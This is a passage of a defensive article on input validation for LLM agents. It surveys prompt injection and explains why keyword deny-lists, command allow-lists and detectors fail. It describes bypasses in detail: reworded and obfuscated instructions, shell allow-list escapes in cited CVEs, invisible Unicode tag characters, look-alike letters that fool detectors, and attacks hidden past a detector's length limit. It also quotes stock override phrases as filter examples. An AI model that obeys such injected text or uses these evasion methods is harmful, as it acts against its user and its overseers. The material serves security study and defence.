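# Common mistakes in validating the inputs of LLM agents

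## How text reaches an LLM agent, and what validation can do

Input validation means checking data before a program acts on it. For example, a web form might reject a date of birth in the future. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a system trained to continue text, repeatedly chooses actions and reads their results. Most of these actions are tool calls, which are requests for the surrounding program to do something, such as search a database, open a web page, run code or send a message. The text an agent reads influences what it does next, so its developers have to decide which text to let in, in what form, and what that text can cause the agent to do.

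Many developers validate an agent's inputs with methods that worked well in older software, such as a list of banned phrases or a filter on what the user types. Several of these methods are anti-patterns when applied to agents, meaning common designs that look like solutions but fail in predictable ways. They fail mostly because of how text reaches the model and what the model does with it.

### One cycle of the loop

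An e-mail assistant might have three tools, for searching a mailbox, reading a message and sending a message. Its user asks it to find the plumber's latest invoice and forward it to her accountant. The assistant's program first builds a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive. The prompt contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the three tools, any notes the assistant has kept from earlier sessions, and the user's request. The program sends the prompt to the model, which returns a tool call consisting of the word "search" and a query about a plumber's invoice. The program runs the search and completes one cycle by appending the result, a list of senders, dates and subject lines, to the prompt.

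The program then sends the longer text to the model again. The model returns a call to read one of the messages, and the program appends the message's body to the text. On the next pass, the model returns a call to send a message, with the accountant's address, a covering note and the attachment. Eventually the model returns an ordinary sentence with no tool call, and it is the user's turn again.

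*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, divides the same loop into six steps. The agent receives its prompts, may retrieve documents from a reference database, may reason about a plan, generates a tool call, executes it, and adds the result to its context (the text the model can read at that moment). OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which documents the company's coding agent, adds that the program includes the conversation history in the prompt with every new message from the user. Once a sentence enters the conversation, the model therefore reads it again at later steps unless the program trims it.

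A stranger's words first reach the e-mail assistant in the subject lines, one cycle before it opens a message. The user may never have looked at that message.

### Who can write to each input surface

An input surface is any path by which text enters the model's context. The e-mail assistant has input surfaces besides its chat window, and it gains more if its developer later gives it a memory and connects it to a second agent that manages the calendar.

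| Input surface | In the e-mail assistant | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | Standing instructions; what search, read and send do | The developer, and the supplier of any tool the developer did not write |
| User message | The request about the invoice | The user, and the author of anything she pastes in |
| Retrieved content | Subject lines, message bodies, attachments | Anyone who can send her an e-mail |
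| Tool output | Delivery reports and errors from the mail server | The server's operator, and anyone whose text the server repeats |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions | The agent, and indirectly the author of anything it had read when it made the notes |
| Message from another agent | The calendar agent's reply about a free afternoon | The other agent, and the author of anything that agent has read |

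Developers most easily mistake memory and messages from other agents for internal text, because their own software produced them. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how a document that an agent retrieves in a routine web search can corrupt its long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. A malicious server that offers tools to agents can also hide instructions in the tools' descriptions. Chu argues that filtering the input and output is enough for a model that takes one input and gives one output. An agent that remembers, plans and talks to other agents has no single input and output to filter.

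Sources differ on how much to trust each kind of input. Wang and colleagues class the system prompt and the user's prompt as trusted and tool results as untrusted. They class reference databases and training data as partially trusted, because most of the research treats these as safe but some attacks go through them. AWS's *Design principles*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, is stricter. It tells developers to treat every input as untrusted, including user inputs, memory reads and messages between agents, and adds that "The agent itself is not a trust boundary". Much of the disagreement stems from who the user is. A mailbox owner who tricks her own assistant can do little with it that she could not do by hand, whereas a customer-service agent on a public website takes all its user messages from strangers.

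### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, distinguishes two forms in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. Injection is direct when a user's own input alters the model's behaviour in unintended ways, and indirect when the text comes from an external source. Indirect injection reaches an agent through content it fetches or receives, so the attacker needs no account on the system and no contact with its user. The direct form includes accidents, where a user triggers odd behaviour without meaning to. Deliberate injection is harder to validate against, because an attacker can reword the input and try again.

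The standard example of indirect prompt injection comes from recruitment. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a hypothetical system that uses a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. If the model follows that line, it treats the candidate's data as an instruction.

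Researchers have turned more towards indirect injection as agents have spread. Wang and colleagues collected 37 papers on attacks up to October 2025, 17 on direct injection and 20 on indirect. In 30 of them, the attacker's goal was to change what the system did, for example by hijacking its actions, and in only four it was to obtain confidential data. These counts reflect what interests researchers more than what criminals do.

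### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Most web developers have met a similar problem in SQL injection, which has been around for nearly thirty years. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a web page asks for a surname and the program pastes the answer into a query. The database receives a single string and parses it, using grammar and punctuation to tell commands from values. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the value early, and the database then treats the rest of the "surname" as a command.

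A parameterised query removes this vulnerability. The program sends the query with a placeholder for the surname, and the database fixes the structure of the command from that text alone. The program sends the surname separately, and the database only compares it with the entries in a column, whatever characters it contains. This works just as well against attacks that no one has invented yet, because it doesn't depend on inspecting the surname for signs of an attack.

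A language model has no placeholder of this kind. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model receives them as a single sequence and predicts what comes next. That sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the plumber's e-mail. Programs insert separators between the parts, but the separators are part of the sequence too. Wang and colleagues trace prompt injection to the model processing the whole context as one text, in which untrusted passages can imitate trusted ones. Training can make a model more likely to follow the system prompt than a passage in an e-mail, but no component enforces this learned tendency the way a database enforces the difference between a command and a value.

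The comparison with SQL also fails because an e-mail often should change what an assistant does, whereas a surname should never change what a query does. If the user writes "see what the landlord needs and sort it out", the landlord's message has to influence the agent's actions, within limits. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks and criticise existing benchmarks for neglecting them. When the user's prompt specifies the whole task, a defence can score well just by blocking outside text. So even if a model separated instructions from data perfectly, its developer would still have to decide how far the data may influence what the agent does.

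### The "inherently confusable deputy"

Because LLMs do not separate instructions from data, David C concludes that developers should stop thinking of prompt injection as a form of code injection. In his account, detecting attacks, training models to put instructions above data, and marking the data for the model all try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. He prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, which is a program that can be induced to use its privileges by someone who lacks them. For example, suppose an office print service has permission to read every file. If a clerk can get it to print a payslip that he has no right to open, the service is a confused deputy. The usual repair is to make the service check the clerk's permissions instead of its own.

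The e-mail assistant fits the description because it can send mail from the user's account and a stranger cannot. The usual repair is hard to apply here. When the model returns a call to send a message, nothing in the call reliably shows whose wish it carries out, because the user's request and the stranger's e-mail went into the same sequence. This is one way to explain why David C calls the model "inherently confusable". He argues that a developer can make a successful attack less likely and less damaging but cannot remove the risk.

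Developers should assume that, in the worst case, an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. They should rely more on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code outside the model that limits what the system can do, than on keeping malicious text away from the model. They should distrust any product whose seller claims that it "stops" prompt injection. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may be a poor choice for the job.

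The argument rests on how current models work, not on a measurement or a proof. David C says only that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a remedy like the one for SQL injection. Someone may yet build a model that keeps instructions and data apart internally, but the limited testing so far gives little reason to expect an easy fix. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low latency. Of the defences that strictly limited the agent's actions, some cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent, and others refused so early that the agent became useless for complex tasks.

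David C also expects a wave of attacks like the one involving SQL injection if developers build LLMs into most applications without designing for prompt injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites and few of them had dealt with the risk. It took a decade of break-ins to bring better defaults.

### Four operations that go by the name of validation

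When developers say that an agent "validates its input", they may mean checking format, cleaning text, judging intent, or authorising an action. A program can check a format, apply an authorisation rule, or carry out a cleaning step with certainty. However, it cannot be sure that cleaning has made the text safe, and it can only estimate intent. Many problems arise when developers perform one of these operations and assume it has achieved the purpose of another.

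A format check tests whether data has the right structure. Before the e-mail assistant sends anything, its program can verify that the recipient field holds exactly one well-formed address and that the attachment exists in the mailbox. Such checks take little effort, and they achieve more when the format is narrower. For example, a field that accepts only a calendar date cannot hold a sentence. But a format check cannot distinguish an attacker's address from the accountant's, because both are well formed. The body of an e-mail is free text, so any sentence passes the check.

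Cleaning changes the text before the model receives it, for example by stripping out markup, deleting invisible characters or cutting a message to a maximum length. The program can guarantee that none of the invisible characters on its list remain, which defeats attacks that depend on them. In older software, cleaning often stopped more attacks because they needed particular characters, such as the punctuation that ends a value in SQL. An instruction to a language model needs no special characters and can be written in ordinary prose.

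No fixed rule can determine whether a passage is trying to take control of the agent. The same sentence, "Please send me the signed contract today", could be a routine request from a colleague or an attempted theft by an impostor. Blocking known phrases does not help much, since an attacker can rephrase without limit, as David C warns. A detector is a separate model or service that labels text as safe or as an attack before the agent's model reads it. It can take more of the wording into account, but its label is still an estimate, so it can miss attacks and flag safe text.

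Authorisation happens after the model has returned a tool call and before the program runs it. The program checks the call against a rule. For example, the rule might allow the assistant to write only to people in the user's address book, or require the user to press a button before anything is sent. Code can apply such a rule without determining why the model returned the call, which is useful because the cause may be text in someone's attachment. But the check can't make up for a bad rule. If the rule covers only recipients and the user's accountant is approved, the program will let the assistant send her the wrong document.

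Code also has to enforce the rule. A line in the system prompt that forbids writing to strangers is more text for the model to process, and an attacker's text may override it. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, reports the foundation's advice that system prompts, tool schemas and other hidden context should not be the only control for authorisation. AWS likewise lists input filters separately from the check on actions, and calls for human approval of critical actions even where the filters are in place.

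### Error rates and adaptive attackers

Estimates of intent can be wrong, so testers describe them with rates. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. In tests of a detector alone, the same term means the share of attacks that the detector passes as harmless. The two figures can differ a good deal for the same defence, since an attack may get past the detector and then fail to change what the model does. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a check wrongly blocks. If the e-mail assistant reads 200 harmless messages a day, a false positive rate of 1% means that the check blocks about two of them daily, and a user who misses invoices as a result may well switch it off.

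An attack with a low success rate can still be likely to succeed if the attacker tries many times. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and attempts are independent, someone who makes 300 attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. Resending a failed message 300 times will mostly fail again, while a person who learns from each failure can do better than this estimate.

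Security researchers use the term "adaptive attacker" for someone who knows or probes the defence and changes the attack until it succeeds. Probing does not require access to the model's internals. The attacker had none in 28 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, and 14 of the 37 used automated search to find wording that worked. This trial and error leaves traces, such as failed tool calls. David C advises developers to log these, which may reveal an attacker who is still developing the attack.

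### The OWASP lists

These problems appear on two lists that OWASP maintains. The current edition of one, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, is dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection is first, as it was in the previous edition. SC Media lists the other nine, in order, as sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs), supply chain risks, poisoning of data or models, unbounded consumption (use so heavy that it blocks the service or runs up its costs), misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which retrieval systems store text), and improper handling of output. Excessive agency has risen from sixth place to third.

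OWASP ranks prompt injection first more because of expert judgement than recorded incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP concedes that prompt injection would not make the list if raw incident counts decided it. OWASP attributes this to teams defending hard against injection, so that fewer clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but public records alone cannot rule out that attackers have rarely tried it so far. OWASP's main advice, which holds either way, is that developers should assume someone will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and should limit what the model may do and where its outputs may go. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, similarly asks for enforceable controls on systems that will sometimes be fooled.

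OWASP (2025) released a companion list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on 10 December 2025, after more than a year of work with over 100 researchers and practitioners. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, name its entries: agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure inter-agent communication, cascading failures, human-agent trust exploitation, and rogue agents. Prompt injection has no entry under its own name. Hidden prompts that use an assistant to steal data come under goal hijack. Poisoned memory and forged messages between agents have their own entries, and a check on what the user types would not catch either.

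## Blocking forbidden words and commands

A keyword filter blocks any text that contains a word or phrase on a list. It is an easy first defence for an agent, since a developer can write one in an afternoon and it needs no second model. The list is a deny-list, so the program accepts anything that is not on it, whereas a program with an allow-list refuses anything that is not on the list. The difference matters most when the developer forgets something, because a gap in a deny-list lets an attack through, perhaps without anyone noticing, while a gap in an allow-list blocks a harmless request and the user complains.

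Keyword filters rely on the assumption that future attacks will reuse phrases from past ones. This assumption holds up better in some older security software. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026), a study of attacks on robots, points out that the attacks network intrusion systems look for have a fixed syntactic structure. Changing that structure may break the attack, whereas an instruction in ordinary prose has no such structure to preserve.

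### A filter with three phrases

Suppose the developer of the e-mail assistant blocks every message that contains "ignore previous instructions", "disregard the above" or "system override". The filter converts each message to lower case first, so capital letters make no difference. It then receives five messages.

| Message | Contains a listed phrase? | Result | Right result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack copied word for word from a blog, with the first phrase in it | Yes | Blocked | Yes |
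| The same demand, reworded as a polite request from a colleague | No | Accepted | No |
| A security newsletter that explains prompt injection and quotes the first phrase | Yes | Blocked | No |
| A landlord's note: "Please ignore previous instructions about the side gate" | Yes | Blocked | No |
| The plumber's invoice | No | Accepted | Yes |

The filter gets three of the five wrong. It misses the reworded attack, which makes exactly the same request as the copied one but shares no listed phrase with it. It also blocks the newsletter and the landlord's note, which contain a listed phrase but no improper request. Blocking the newsletter is a particular problem if the user works in security, because the filter then hides reports about the attacks it is meant to stop.

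### Why a longer list does not close the gap

Developers naturally respond by adding the reworded attack to the list, but an attacker can reword it in more ways than a developer is likely to list. Suppose the attack is a sentence with five important words, and the attacker can choose each from six alternatives. That gives 6⁵, or 7,776, versions, before the attacker changes the word order, splits the sentence or translates it. A developer who adds 500 of these versions has covered about 6% of them. The attacker needs only one of the others, and can find it by trying a few.

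A shorter pattern, such as the single word "ignore" or "instructions", would catch a good share of the 7,776 versions, but it would also block a lot of ordinary office mail. No choice of words prevents both missed attacks and lost messages, because attackers and colleagues use the same words. An attacker can also disguise the characters of a listed word, which is a separate problem with its own remedies.

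David C of the NCSC warns about this endless rephrasing. He recommends some imperfect techniques because they make attacks harder, but he advises particular caution about deny-listing. He gives no measurements, but Dorzhiev's experiment provides some.

### A keyword filter in front of a robot

Dorzhiev, at Pennsylvania State University, tested attacks on a simulated wheeled robot that takes orders from written labels in its surroundings. Software extracts the text from a camera image and passes it to a language model, which returns an action such as "move to zone A". Ordinary code then turns the action into motion. An attack succeeded if the robot headed for zone B when its proper order was to go to zone A. Without a filter, three simple attacks succeeded in an average of 83.5% of runs across five models.

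Dorzhiev then put a two-stage filter in front of the controller. The first stage checks the text for listed keywords and a few structural patterns, such as an imitation of a system message. If nothing matches, the text goes straight to the controller. If the text mentions both zones, the filter blocks it immediately. Any other match sends the text to the second stage, where another language model classifies it as safe or malicious. If that stage produces an error, the filter blocks the text.

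The filter stopped every attack whose pattern was on its list. For a harder test, Dorzhiev wrote 19 disguised versions, which used synonyms, fake corrections from a supervisor, false claims of authority, odd encodings and misleading context. Each version ran 30 times (570 trials in total) with Llama-3.3-70B as the controller.

| Outcome | Disguised texts (of 19) |
|---|---|
| First stage blocked it for naming both zones | 9 |
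| First stage matched another pattern, and the second model judged it malicious | 5 |
| First stage passed it as clean, and the robot went to zone B | 2 |
| First stage passed it as clean, and the controller ignored it | 3 |

One of the two successful texts replaced a verb on the list with a synonym, and it worked in all 30 trials. The other had hyphens between its letters, and it worked in 28. Those 58 successes in 570 trials give the 10.2% that Dorzhiev reports as the headline rate, but this rate depends on the mix of texts in the test. An attacker who discovers the missing synonym has no reason to keep using the other 18 versions, and would succeed close to 100% of the time.

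The second model judged all five texts it received to be malicious. Five others never reached it because the first stage had passed them as clean. Dorzhiev concludes that the security of the whole filter depends on how complete the keyword list is. Other developers could easily repeat this mistake, since running the model only on texts flagged by a keyword check looks like a sensible way to save computation. Although a keyword match can be a good reason to examine a text more closely, the lack of one doesn't justify skipping further checks.

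An attack can fail even when the filter misses it, so testers should record what the filter passed separately from what the agent did. In this experiment, the keyword stage passed 5 of 19 texts (26%), but the attack worked with only 2 of the 19 (11%). One text that the controller ignored misspelled the name of the zone. The filter missed it, but the controller still returned "move to zone A" in all 30 trials. Dorzhiev regards this as incidental robustness that nobody should rely on, and a different controller might well interpret the misspelling correctly.

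The rule against naming both zones stopped more texts than anything else. An earlier evaluation with a simplified first stage had given a bypass rate of 52.6%. Dorzhiev found that the rule blocked every fake business correction, a category that had previously got through every time. The rule is based on the fact that a proper order in this warehouse names one destination, and has little to do with how attacks are worded.

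The rule probably blocks some legitimate inputs, but the experiment could not measure how often. One of the 19 texts only reported that a package had moved from zone A to zone B that morning, which on another day might be true and useful. Dorzhiev tested for false positives with 20 harmless commands, and the filter blocked none of them. But each command named a single zone, so none could have triggered the rule. The sample was also small. A filter that wrongly blocks 14% of harmless inputs would still block none out of 20 about 5% of the time.

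### A deny-list of shell commands

Developers also use deny-lists to check the commands that a model returns. Many coding agents have a tool that passes a line of text to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A deny-list can miss dangerous commands here even though a shell, unlike English, has a fixed grammar and the dangerous commands have names. A shell is also a programming language, so it can assemble a command from pieces or decode it from another form before running it, and the command's name need not appear anywhere in the line.

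MS-Agent, ModelScope's framework for building agents, has a shell tool. Its check_safe() method compares each command with a deny-list of regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. In March 2026, the CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* warned that attackers could bypass this list. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-2256 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of software flaws.

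An attacker can use indirect prompt injection, placing text in a document or code that a user asks the agent to analyse. The text leads the model to return a command that passes check_safe(), and the shell runs it with all the privileges of the agent's process. The centre calls deny-lists "inherently fragile" and lists encoding, obfuscation and alternative shell syntax as common ways to bypass them.

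According to the copy of the CVE record in GCVE's *Command injection vulnerability in ModelScope's ms-agent* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) scored the flaw at 6.5 out of 10, or "medium", under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CISA gave this score because it rated the harm to confidentiality and integrity as low and expected none to availability. It also noted that a demonstration of the attack existed and that attackers could automate it.

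That is hard to reconcile with the CERT Coordination Center's description, in which an attacker might modify system files, steal sensitive data and move on to other machines. How bad the flaw is in practice depends on what the agent's process has permission to do. A developer whose agent runs with broad privileges should plan for the attacks the centre describes and not be much reassured by the number.

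The centre notified ModelScope on 15 January and had received neither a patch nor a statement when it published its note. The record lists versions up to v1.6.0rc1, a pre-release, as affected. Snyk's *Arbitrary Command Injection Affecting ms-agent package* (2026) lists only versions before 1.6.0, which implies the full release no longer has the flaw. The centre suggests replacing the deny-list with strict allow-lists, isolating the tools that run commands, and giving the agent as few privileges as possible.

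### An allow-list of command names

An allow-list can fail too if its entries cover more than the developer intended. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. By default, it asks the user to approve each terminal command, but users can list commands that the agent may run without asking. In January 2026, MITRE added a flaw in this allow-list to the CVE catalogue as CVE-2026-22708, *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026).

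In versions before 2.3, certain shell built-ins could run without being on the list and without the user's approval. A built-in is a command that the shell carries out without starting another program. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent run these built-ins and change its environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. Some of these settings affect what a trusted command does, so the next approved command could do something the user had not approved.

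Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, which summarises a report by OWASP, gives "git branch" as an example of such a command. A programmer would normally approve it readily, because it usually just lists the parallel versions of a project. According to the article, the allow-list made the attack easier by automatically approving the commands the attacker needed. The user had approved the command by name, but what it did also depended on settings that an attacker could change.

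Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* that defences designed for human operators, such as allow-lists, can fail when an agent runs the commands. A plausible reason is that an agent that has read a stranger's text may sabotage the settings before running a familiar command, which a programmer would rarely do to her own settings.

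GitHub, which issued the Cursor record, scored the flaw at 7.2, or "high", under version 4.0 of CVSS. The Croatian listing, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22708*, has a score of 9.8 under version 3.1. The two scores also differ on attack complexity, which is high in GitHub's and low in the Croatian listing's. Neither score shows whether Cursor's flaw was worse than MS-Agent's.

The same allow-list had failed before. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025), an attacker could run a command without approval in versions before 1.3 by nesting it inside another. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another fault in the checking function, which let unlisted commands through in versions from 1.3.4 up to 2.0. Cursor's developers fixed these flaws one at a time. A checker that predicts how a shell will handle a line must match the shell's behaviour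 in every detail, because any mismatch could let an unapproved command run.

In an earlier edition of *Agent Security*, Cursor wrote that it did not consider the list "to be a security control". The current edition describes the modes for running commands without approval as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". Users may still trust the list more than these descriptions warrant. Listed commands run without approval and, according to Cursor's terminal documentation, also skip the restrictions of the sandbox, a confined environment for running commands.

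Even with a perfect parser, a list of approved commands can let an agent run code the user never approved. Cursor's agent can modify most files in a project without approval. If the user puts the command that runs the project's tests on the list, the agent can write any code into a test and then run it with that command, without changing the command or its arguments.

### What keyword filters still do well

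A keyword filter stops attackers who copy a known attack without changing it. Dorzhiev's filter blocked every pattern on its list, including one from a deliberately blurred image in which the text-recognition software had lost a capital letter. Such a filter adds almost no cost or delay. After an incident, a developer can add the attacker's exact wording to the list within minutes, while changing the agent's design might take weeks.

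Keyword matches are also worth logging. David C suggests that logs might include everything that goes into and comes out of the model, and keyword matches can help the security team find the interesting entries. False positives do less harm in a log than when they block an input. If a newsletter about prompt injection is flagged, an analyst spends a few seconds on it and the user still receives it.

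It therefore makes sense to log most matches and let the message continue to the agent's other checks. Blocking suits long, distinctive strings from real attacks, which ordinary mail is unlikely to contain. The filter's reply to a blocked message should not name the phrase that matched, because that would tell the attacker which word to change. An empty log is weak evidence of safety, since an attack paraphrased to evade the filter would not be logged either.

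### Closed sets, parsed arguments and narrow functions

A safer design describes legitimate requests instead of attacks. This only works where legitimate requests are few and regular, which is more often true of an agent's actions than of the text it reads. For example, the developer of the e-mail assistant can't list every acceptable e-mail but can list what the assistant may do after reading one.

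The strictest form of input validation accepts only typed values from closed sets. For example, a tool that files messages might take the name of one of the user's existing folders, a calendar date and a whole number from 1 to 50. The program rejects any other value. A single free-text parameter called "command" would remove this protection, so a developer should add one only when the job requires it.

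Some tools have to accept more complicated values, which the validator should parse completely before deciding whether to allow them. For a file path, it should follow any links to find the actual file, then check that this file is inside the project's folder. For a command, it should check the program being run, every option and every argument, and refuse anything it cannot parse. Options need to be checked as carefully as program names, because a single option can make a harmless command overwrite a file or start another program.

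Often the agent doesn't need a shell. If a coding agent has to list a project's branches, for example, the developer can write a function that takes only the project's identifier. The function runs git directly, with fixed arguments and with environment variables that the developer has set. No shell interprets the command, so punctuation in the identifier has no special meaning. This keeps the model's output separate from the command, as a parameterised query keeps input values separate from the SQL code.

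Narrow functions take time to write, and an agent with 20 of them can do less than an agent with a shell. They also don't suit jobs that consist of running new code, such as testing a program, where the developer has to confine the code instead. A closed set also doesn't show who wanted an action done. In Dorzhiev's warehouse, "move to zone B" is a valid order, so someone who replaces a label with those words can get past both a keyword filter and a closed set. With the closed set, the worst they can do is send a robot to the wrong zone.

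## Checking a different text from the one the model reads

A detector protects an agent only if it examines the text the model reads, and in many agents it examines a different version. It might discard some characters, stop after the first page, or receive a link to a document while the model receives the document itself. A "safe" verdict can then be correct for the detector's version without telling the developer whether the model's version is safe.

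Older software has the same problem. MITRE lists it in a catalogue of software weaknesses as *CWE-180*, "validate before canonicalize". Canonicalising data, or normalising it, means converting it to one standard form. In MITRE's example, a program accepts a file path if it begins with the name of a safe folder. Only afterwards does the program resolve the path, along with any symbols that mean "go up one folder", so an approved path can lead outside that folder. The fix is to resolve the path first and then check the result.

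This works for file paths because the check and the file system can use the same rule to resolve them. There is no such rule for a language model, which can often make sense of misspellings, digits in place of letters, and dozens of languages. Normalising the input removes many, but not all, of the differences between what the check reads and what the model reads. These differences come from the text's characters, its length, and the form in which it arrives.

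### Invisible and look-alike characters

Computers store text as numbers, and the Unicode standard gives each character its own number. Some characters look the same but have different numbers, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". If a Cyrillic letter replaces the matching Latin one in a word, a keyword filter treats the result as a different word and a small detector may not recognise it, but a large model often reads it without trouble.

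Other characters are invisible. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested the 235 characters in Unicode's "control" and "format" categories and found 130 that had no visible effect in a terminal, a text document or a CSV file. Some of these may show up in other programs, so a person viewing a message in one program can't be sure what it contains.

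An attacker can hide instructions in Unicode "tag" characters, which amount to an invisible copy of the basic Latin alphabet. Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection* traces this technique to January 2024, when the security researcher Riley Goodside demonstrated it against ChatGPT. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes how an e-mail assistant asked to summarize a message could also follow an invisible instruction to delete the inbox. AWS found in its tests that models and programming languages can interpret the same characters very differently, which leaves gaps in filters.

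*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measures how often models obey invisible instructions. Graves gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 30 trivia questions, each containing an invisible instruction to give a different answer, and counted how often the model gave only that answer. The full experiment produced 8,308 outputs.

| What the model had | Share of outputs that followed the invisible instruction |
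|---|---|
| No tools and no hint | At most 1.1% for any model |
| A tool for running Python code, but no hint | 0–11% |
| The same tool, and a hint about the encoding | Up to 98–100% for the most susceptible combinations |

The hints were in the system prompt, where the author of an ordinary e-mail cannot write. The high figures therefore show what models can decode when told how, and the low ones are a better guide to what a stranger's e-mail would achieve. Graves points out that some attackers can influence the rest of the prompt, for example by supplying a tool's description. An agent that can run code is also at more risk than a chatbot, because it can decode the characters with a short program.

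Models from different companies also differed in which encoding they followed more often. With the code tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed 69–70% of instructions written in one invisible encoding and almost none written in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed all of the instructions in tag characters and 48–68% of those in the other encoding. Graves suspects that the companies' tokenisers, which split text into tokens, treat these characters differently, but did not test this. If that is right, a detector built on one company's model may miss characters that another company's model can read.

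### Six detectors and twelve alterations

In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) measured how well detectors recognise malicious prompts whose characters have been altered. They used 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its safety training. They altered each prompt in 12 ways, such as swapping letters for look-alikes or digits, adding invisible characters, and hiding the whole text inside an emoji. Then they counted how many altered prompts each detector labelled harmless.

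They tested six detectors, five of them on injections. The table shows their results next to the share of unaltered injections each detector missed.

| Detector | Missed when unaltered | Missed when altered (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 0.9% | 88.0% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 61.7% | 77.3% |
| Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield | 41.1% | 72.0% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70.4% |
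| Protect AI, version 2 | 15.9% | 20.3% |

The altered characters reduced detection most for Vijil's and Meta's detectors, which had been almost perfect. The first version of Protect AI's detector already missed most undisguised injections, so its 77% is a smaller change than it seems. The second version did much better, and only the two techniques that hide text in emoji or tag characters often evaded it. The sixth detector, Nvidia's NeMo Guard, is built to detect jailbreaks and missed 72.5% of the altered ones.

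Hackett and colleagues placed the detectors in front of GPT-4o-mini, but counted an attack as successful if the detector labelled it harmless, regardless of how the model responded. On average, 90% of injections using tag characters evaded the detectors, yet Graves found that GPT-4o-mini followed instructions in tag characters in only 0.1% of tests. Replacing letters with digits got 81% of injections past the detectors, and is probably more dangerous because many models can read the result. Hackett and colleagues did check whether altered prompts still worked, but say that this needs more rigorous measurement.

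They attribute part of the problem to training, since a detector may never have seen a kind of altered text that the much larger model behind it learned to read. They also evaded detectors by paraphrasing, replacing words with synonyms, but in that case the detector and the model read the same text.

### Text beyond the detector's limit

Many detectors are small models that accept much less text than the agent's model does. If a detector reads only the first 512 tokens of a 20,000-token document, it checks about 2.6% of what the agent's model will read, and an attacker can put an instruction anywhere in the rest.

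The history of Model Armor, Google's detection service, shows how easily a developer could overlook this. According to an early version of Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the prompt injection filter had a limit of 2,000 tokens. Beyond that, detection became less accurate, "but no error is returned". According to the *Model Armor release notes*, Google Cloud raised the limit to 10,000 tokens in July 2025 and began to report when a filter had skipped detection. In August 2026, it raised the limit again, to 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters. The service scans only the first 256 web addresses in a text, and Google Cloud warns that it skips files and images larger than 4 MB.

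Reporting a skipped check helps only if the agent's program reacts to the report. According to Google Cloud's documentation, a filter that finds an attack returns "MATCH_FOUND" regardless of the text's length. If it finds none, it returns "NO_MATCH_FOUND" for a text within the length limit and "EXECUTION_SKIPPED" for a longer one. A program that blocks text only when it receives "MATCH_FOUND" will treat an unfinished check as a pass.

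The check may also not run. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, documentation for a testing tool, warns that when Model Armor is unavailable, Google's Vertex service can carry on without it. A normal reply therefore doesn't prove that Model Armor screened the input. Microsoft's Prompt Shields had a safer design in this respect. According to Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, inputs over the 10,000-character limit caused an error, which a developer is more likely to notice than a skipped check.

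### Reading every window and still missing the attack

The usual remedy for a short limit is to split the text. Meta's *Prompt Guard* recommends splitting longer prompts into segments that fit the detector's 512-token window and scanning them in parallel. A 20,000-token document needs 40 windows. If any window looks like an attack, the program blocks the whole document. This catches an instruction that fits inside one window, wherever it is in the document.

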